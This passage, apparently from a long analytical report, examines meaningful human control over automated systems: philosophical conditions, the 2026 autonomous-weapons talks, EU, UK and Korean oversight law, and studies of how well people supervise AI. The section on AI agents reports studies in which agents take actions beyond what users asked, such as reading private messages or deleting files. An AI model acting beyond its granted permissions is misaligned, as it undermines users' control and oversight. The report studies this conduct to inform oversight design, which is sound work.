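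In the benefits case, the office believed that the parent was employed and wanted to stop incorrect payments, so a system that tracked the office's motives would cut the family off. But the parent had lost the job, which was a normative reason to keep paying. Veluwenkamp's reading is better here because otherwise a machine that carried out its owner's mistakes would satisfy the condition.

But supporters of the framework also use tracking to identify who is responsible, and this reading makes that difficult. They say that if a car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is responsible for what it does. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. On these theories, a reason to prevent a death applies equally to the driver, the designer and the regulator, so the car's response to it does not show which of them is responsible.

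Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters could reject those moral theories, which would be a drawback because so many people accept some version of them. They could return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the framework. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely only on tracing for that. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and it is the most useful for law because it separates whether a system behaves as it should from who must answer for it.

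### A driver, a clerk and an airbag

The two conditions give different results for people who all seem, at first, to be badly placed to control a machine.

A driver in a partly automated car may be attentive, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and still have only half a second between noticing that the car has failed to recognise a crossing lorry and the impact. Tracking fails in this case, even if the brakes work, because the car does not respond to the lorry or to the driver's wish to arrive alive.

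Tracing is harder to judge. If the driver knew that the car sometimes missed lorries and that others would blame them for a crash, the 2018 wording of the condition seems to be satisfied, and responsibility would trace back to the decision to switch the system on. That might be fair for a professional test driver but would be harsh for an ordinary motorist. Veluwenkamp's later summary adds that the person must have the right mental and physical capacities for the role, and no driver can react instantly. This stricter version is preferable, and the driver does not meet it. An engineer who knew about the defect and accepted responsibility for it could still meet it. The condition would not be met if, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio fear, the manufacturer used its terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to a driver who overestimated the car.

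The clerk in the benefits office has full authority over stopping payments, since they continue until the clerk clicks. Tracking still fails for any family whose payroll record is out of date, even if most flags are correct. The clerk is part of the system and could have corrected the software's mistake, but only with information that the screen did not show.

Tracing also fails for the clerk, who knows who will get the blame but can't understand why the software flagged this family. Veluwenkamp makes the same point about people who approve recommendations without enough information to assess them. They may not know when to intervene, so they can't fairly be held responsible for failing to. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar example, in which a hiring manager rejects a Black applicant on the advice of a biased tool. The tool is accredited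 and gives no reasons, so the manager justifiably believes that it is fair. According to an argument Kozlovski reports, the manager is not to blame for the discrimination because he lacked the knowledge that blame requires. Tracing might succeed elsewhere in the benefits case, but only if someone at the office or the software company both understood the matching and accepted responsibility for its errors. More probably, the engineers expected the office to check the results, while the office assumed that the software was right.

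An airbag inflates too fast for anyone to operate or stop it, but an ordinary, well-designed one still satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. It satisfies tracking if it inflates in a serious crash but not when the car hits a pothole, because passengers, engineers and regulators all have reason to want that. It satisfies tracing if the engineers who set the trigger understand the device and accept that people will blame them when it fails. An airbag that hit a small child as hard as an adult would fail the tracking condition, even if it worked as its makers intended.

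So the airbag, which has no human in or on the loop, is the system under meaningful human control. This is a serious problem for any rule that measures control by counting human approvals. But it does not follow that the benefits office could dismiss its clerks. Very few reasons bear on whether to inflate an airbag, and engineers can test nearly all of them in advance, whereas a decision to stop a family's income depends on many more, some of which only the family knows.

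### Is the concept too vague or too demanding?

Kozlovski describes meaningful human control as still relatively vague and contested in law, citing Scott Robbins, Jovana Davidovic and Merel Ekelhof. Tracking and tracing partly answer this complaint, because a proposal can fail them. But both conditions depend on words such as "relevant" and "proper", which are open to interpretation. Tracing, for example, requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, and Kozlovski notes that this could mean knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. He defends the vagueness as deliberate, since it lets designers adapt the conditions to different settings. That is a fair defence of a philosophical framework, but a court or an inspector would have to know which kind of understanding the rule required.

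The objection that the concept is too demanding has more force against tracking. Kozlovski himself compares tracking to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems act on human goals and values. A system would have to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance, which people often fail to do. He adds that the balance may not favour any single option. One job applicant may have more experience and another better references, without either being the better choice overall. The system then has no single correct answer to track, and software that ranks one applicant first may hide the fact that someone still has to choose.

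Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose making the machine's task easier. A city can give automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist, and an army can restrict a weapon to operations that suit it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. That makes the demand more realistic, but a regulator would still have to answer the original question of how much control is enough.

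### How states have negotiated control over weapons

Governments have argued over what "meaningful human control" requires since the phrase entered diplomacy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote several early positions. Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found broad agreement on a slightly different requirement, human control over a weapon's "critical functions". By November 2015, nine states had called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

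The main alternative to the term "control" is "judgment", which United States policy uses. An expert quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven considered "judgment" the more passive word. A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to launch a weapon but have no control over it an hour later. This would satisfy the tracing condition if the commander really understood what the weapon would do, but it would not satisfy Asaro's requirement that a human decide on each attack.

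The talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to the Finnish research institute FIIA. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 a critical juncture because the mandate of the convention's expert group would expire just as a review conference met.

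The expert group finished its work in September 2026. Diplomats from the United States and Russia spent the final 15 hours revising the text, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). Tan (2026) summarised the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The two countries had the group delete requirements that AI weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Each side brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three unnamed people and documents it had seen.

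The loss of "predictable" may matter more than the loss of human review. Reviewing targets can be reduced to pressing a button when a light goes on, whereas a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot satisfy the tracing condition. US domestic policy was also changing. Tan reports that a 2023 directive contained several requirements similar to the deleted ones, including the use of human judgement to check autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September.

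The review conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the legal news service JURIST describes the 98 as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument. Midway through the week, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that governments had to act at once if people were to keep meaningful control over force.

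The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Russia has a point, because the duty to spare civilians applies whatever weapon an army uses. But the duty falls on people, and it doesn't specify how an officer should comply when using a machine whose behaviour the officer can't foresee.

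*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the mandate for the next two years grew weaker with each draft.

 Løvold covered the talks and favours a treaty, but the sequence of wordings needs little interpretation.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
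| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide its legal force only after that. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, according to JURIST. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate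 binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

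## What the law requires of human oversight

The EU has passed binding rules on human oversight of civilian AI, while diplomats are still debating whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. The most detailed EU rules, in the AI Act, do not apply yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own.

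### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which are those in the uses or products subject to the Act's main safety duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and gives applications for public benefits as an example of why Europe needs the law. The fraud-detection system in the benefits office would very probably count as high-risk.

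The European Commission's *Article 14* says the provider must design the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A clerk with sixty files waiting will foreseeably approve some of them unread, so the provider should not assume that every review will be careful when designing the system.

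The safeguards must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works. The provider can build them into the product where that is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could keep the "approve" button inactive until the clerk has opened the payroll record, or it could instruct the office to phone every family first. The office could ignore the instructions, but the built-in measure would still work on a busy afternoon.

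The provider must also supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14 | What the clerk would need |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that payroll records can be weeks out of date, and figures on how often flags turn out to be wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice on files with known false flags, and a plain screen instead of a red banner |
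| Interpret the output correctly | The reason for each flag, and an explanation of what the risk score measures |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | A "reject" button as easy to use as "approve", and no penalty for using it |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to halt all suspensions if the payroll data looks wrong |

The last ability refers to a "safe state", and what counts as safe depends on the system. A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving. The benefits system is safe for families if payments continue while the software is off, so a stop button that froze every open case would make things worse.

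Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. Finding people to use those abilities is the deployer's job.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in security camera footage with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

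The word "separately" matters because a second review catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer simply copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the benefit is probably somewhere in between.

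The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may need to act within minutes, so some exception is reasonable. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most damage. No such rule covers benefits decisions, so one clerk can lawfully be the only person checking a decision about a family's income.

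### What the deployer owes the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

The Article does not define these terms, but they are fairly easy to apply to the clerk. Competence would include knowing the benefit rules as well as the software. Authority would mean the clerk could leave the payments running without asking a manager. Support would have to include time. Reviewing sixty files for ten minutes each takes ten hours, so an office that expects one clerk to finish them in a day has not provided enough time.

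Other duties in Article 26 would also have helped the family. The office would have to tell them that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It would have to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, so the record of the flag would still exist when someone corrected the mistake after seven weeks. If it had reason to think that the system presented a risk to people's rights, it would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. It would also have to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, though an office that receives payroll records from another agency might argue that it does not control them.

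The clerk would also have to be trained to a higher standard than most colleagues. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, now requires only that organisations take measures to support literacy, and expressly does not require them to guarantee any level of it. But it kept the duty to appoint competent overseers.

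### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a family's benefits does.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The benefits office would need authorising legislation, because it has no contract with the family and did not ask for their consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such legislation.

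Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a duty under data protection law. Organisations therefore have an incentive to employ someone just to click "approve" so that Article 22 no longer applies.

The law requires the reviewer to do more than click to approve a decision. LOTI advises that a competent person should look properly at the case in good time, and that a token review is not enough. Under guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should likewise have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk had the formal authority but not the data, because the screen showed a score without reasons. For the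 review to be meaningful, the clerk would need to see what triggered the flag, ask the family about it and have time to consider the answer before the payments stopped.

An office can test whether its clerks do this by slipping some files with known false flags into the queue and counting how many the clerks catch. That would be more informative than counting how often they reject flags, which can mislead. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, as in the earlier example, a perfect clerk would still approve 99% of them.

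### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different way around Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman, OQ, to a third party, which then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

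The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced the score automatically. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

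A narrower reading would have left a gap, because the agency could have said that its score was only a preparatory step, and the bank could not have explained the score since it generally did not know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* explains that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

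The family's lawyer could use this judgment to argue that the flag was the real decision. If clerks stopped payments after almost every flag, the office was drawing strongly on the software. The argument is good but not certain to succeed. SCHUFA was a separate company that sent scores to banks, whereas the benefits office runs the system itself and already has to answer for both the flag and the decision to stop payments, so there is a smaller gap in legal protection.

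The judgment also creates a difficulty for diligent offices, because the court did not examine how carefully bank employees reviewed the scores. Clerks who investigate every flag from a very accurate system will still agree with most of them, which to an outsider looks like drawing strongly on the software. A sensible court would probably ask whether the clerks had reached their own view, but the judgment does not set out that test.

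### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming that this would reveal a trade secret. It lost in 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing further.

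According to the judgment (reproduced on BAILII, a free database of court decisions), the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit was very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not afford €10 a month.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its ruling, confirms that people subject to automated credit decisions are entitled to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The full judgment also rejects a detailed account of every step as too long to be intelligible, and holds that complexity does not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

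The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the benefits case, the office could write that the system flagged the file because a payroll record showed a current job, and would not have flagged it otherwise. The family would then know which document to send, and the clerk would benefit just as much from seeing this explanation on the screen.

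A company that wants to protect a trade secret must now show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person requesting access may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The software company therefore couldn't withhold its matching method from the regulator or a court by calling it confidential.

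This right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. If the office proved that the clerk's review was genuine, the family could not rely on this part of the GDPR, though they could still ask to see their data. The office would also still have to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which is the rule it most obviously broke.

### The British and Korean approaches

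The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act states explicitly a requirement that European regulators had to infer from the word "solely".

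Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes how the law changed on 5 February 2026 from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British benefits office could generally let software stop payments if the office informed claimants and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they could cover a disability claim. The family's file concerned a job, so they would be entitled to human intervention after the software had acted, but not necessarily before.

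With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful. This could produce clear rules, but it could also allow a government to declare that a quick click is enough.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. The clerk's decision would easily pass that test because the clerk could have rejected the flag, even though the clerk didn't. It should fail the general test, at least if regulators apply the draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic.

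South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU AI Act. It requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, or services that use it, to have people manage and supervise it. The Act focuses on how a company runs a system, whereas the British test concerns what a person contributed to a particular decision. Under the Korean law, the benefits system would need supervisors who could detect and correct its errors, while the British test would require the clerk to influence the decision about this family.

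### When the rules apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. Under the amending regulation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

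Existing systems may have longer to comply. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a city could still buy an exempt product after the deadline. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A clerk using an unchanged fraud-detection system might therefore wait until then for the training and support that Article 26 requires. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

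The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has officially published a reference to a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. There is therefore no harmonised standard on oversight yet.

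The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the June 2024 text of the Act.

The delay was part of a wider package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The package would also reword Article 22, partly to clarify that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. This change would matter more to banks than to the benefits office, which relies on legislation.

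### Too heavy or too vague?

Some lawyers think these duties are too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and regards the 2026 amendment as a mostly cosmetic change that bought time. Careful oversight certainly takes staff time. If the office gave each flag ten minutes instead of one, it would need ten times as many clerk-hours for the same number of files.

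According to the amending regulation, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected because standards came late and national governments prepared slowly. Those problems are a reason for delay, but they do not show that the oversight duties are excessive. The duties also depend on the risk, and deployers can organise the work as they like. An office that found ten-minute reviews too expensive could ask its provider for fewer and better flags. A public body that can't afford to check the flags should probably not act on them when a family could lose its home.

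The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because "necessary support" sets no minimum time and "meaningful" can cover anything from a short glance to a full investigation. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the regulator had already found that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. Some of them may be skimping on oversight, but others may honestly believe that brief human involvement is enough.

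Defenders can reply that general words are normal in law and that courts make them more precise over time, as the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings did. An exact rule would also be easy to evade. If the law required ten minutes per file, a clerk could leave each file open for ten minutes without reading it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the AI policy researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations look to the GDPR for guidance on oversight. The GDPR helps with questions such as who has authority to change a decision, but it has the same uncertainty about how much review is enough.

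More detailed guidance could fix part of this by describing what a reviewer must see and do before approving a decision. It would not fix a larger omission in Article 26, which requires competent people but sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. An office that trained its clerks well and gave them authority and time could comply with the Article even if they missed most of the wrong flags.

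## How well people supervise automated systems

Rules on human oversight assume that a competent person who has the authority to overrule a machine will usually notice when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared that assumption with the research. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could do so. When they mentioned research, they usually did so to warn that people rely too heavily on algorithmic advice.

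Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by software, others let officials depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green found problems with all of them. Restricting solely automated decisions does not affect the many government systems in which a person already makes the final decision. Permission to override helps only if people override the right cases, and most studies found that they did not. The usual methods of making oversight meaningful also had poor results. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training.

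Green, writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, concluded that oversight rules can do harm, because officials who doubt an algorithm can adopt it anyway and point to the person checking it. He argued that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent correction. Later studies mostly support his pessimism, but they also show more clearly when a reviewer is worth having.

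### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias could lead a clerk to stop a family's payments because of a wrong flag, even when a dismissal letter in the file contradicts it. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The same bias could lead the clerk to overlook an obviously false claim because the software did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Experts make these mistakes too. In research that Green cites, police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

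People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence of good oversight. Green does, however, report one encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

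The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both tendencies in one experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

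About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either system very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attributed the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

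People can apparently absorb an AI's bias even when they reject much of its advice. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with advice from the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with advice from the generic AI.

People deferred to AI more readily in a University of Washington experiment. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias that the researchers had put into simulated AI recommendations. Human review did not remove the bias in either experiment.

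### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

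The averages conceal a large difference. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One team used the same set-up for fake hotel reviews and for photographs of birds:

| Accuracy | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
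| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the figures. It also suggests that the benefits office should divide the work according to who does each part better. Software is probably better than a clerk at matching thousands of payroll records, while the clerk is better at finding out whether a parent still has a job. Having the clerk check the matching would not use that skill.

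In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, as in the benefits office. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. This result is discouraging for rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which rely partly on helping people interpret the output.

If the law rules out leaving a decision to software, the office should compare a clerk who has the software with a clerk who does not, rather than with the better of the clerk and the software working alone. On that comparison, people did better with the software on average. Supporters of oversight may also accept some loss of accuracy so that a person makes the decision, but then they should say that their reason is dignity, not fewer mistakes.

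Some later research has been more favourable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors. This supports getting separate diagnoses from a doctor and an AI system. It gives weaker support for asking the doctor to approve the AI system's diagnosis, since the doctor may then repeat its error.

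### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools and accounts, have made approving actions a routine part of many people's work. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command or delete a file, and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more critically than individual requests.

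Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Neither point easily explains why refusals were so much rarer after many requests.

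*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This was almost as common, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. It was more common among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more requests. Warning staff about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review agent actions closely.

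People without a software background don't do much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these. Some of the approvals were probably harmless, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. No real money or data was at risk, so participants may have been less careful than they would be in real use.

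*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, users could not tell from the request what they were approving. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a much longer script. The reports can't show how often review succeeds, because people rarely report accidents they prevented.

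*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, so these users did not necessarily all trust the agent.

### Checking without finding the mistake

Even people who do check can miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

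Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would never reveal this defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

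The clerk could fail in the same way by reopening the outdated payroll record, seeing the job listed and feeling reassured.

### A thousand flags

Moderately good reviewers may reduce errors only slightly. Suppose the benefits system raises 1,000 flags in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong flags but also overturn 5% of the 900 right ones. They remove 50 errors and add 45, so the number of errors falls only from 100 to 95. If the software improves and the reviewers don't, the net benefit of review shrinks and can become negative.

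| | 100 flags wrong | 10 flags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong flags caught | 50 | 5 |
| Right flags overturned | 45 | About 50 |
| Errors after review | 95 | About 55 |

When one flag in ten is wrong, reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one. When one in a hundred is wrong, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person can reduce the accuracy of a good machine, and this is one way it can happen.

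The total number of errors treats them all as equal, but some do more harm than others. If a wrong suspension costs a family €5,000, catching 50 of them prevents €250,000 of harm. If overturning a correct flag lets €500 of incorrect payments continue until the next check, 45 such mistakes cost €22,500. On these figures, the review is well worth having, although it barely changes the error rate. An office has to decide which mistakes matter most before it can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

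Reviewers also need enough time to check each flag. Four reviewers working seven hours each have a total of 1,680 minutes, or about 1 minute 41 seconds per flag. That might be enough to read the file but not to phone the family. Spending ten minutes on each flag would require 24 reviewers.

### Two results from medicine

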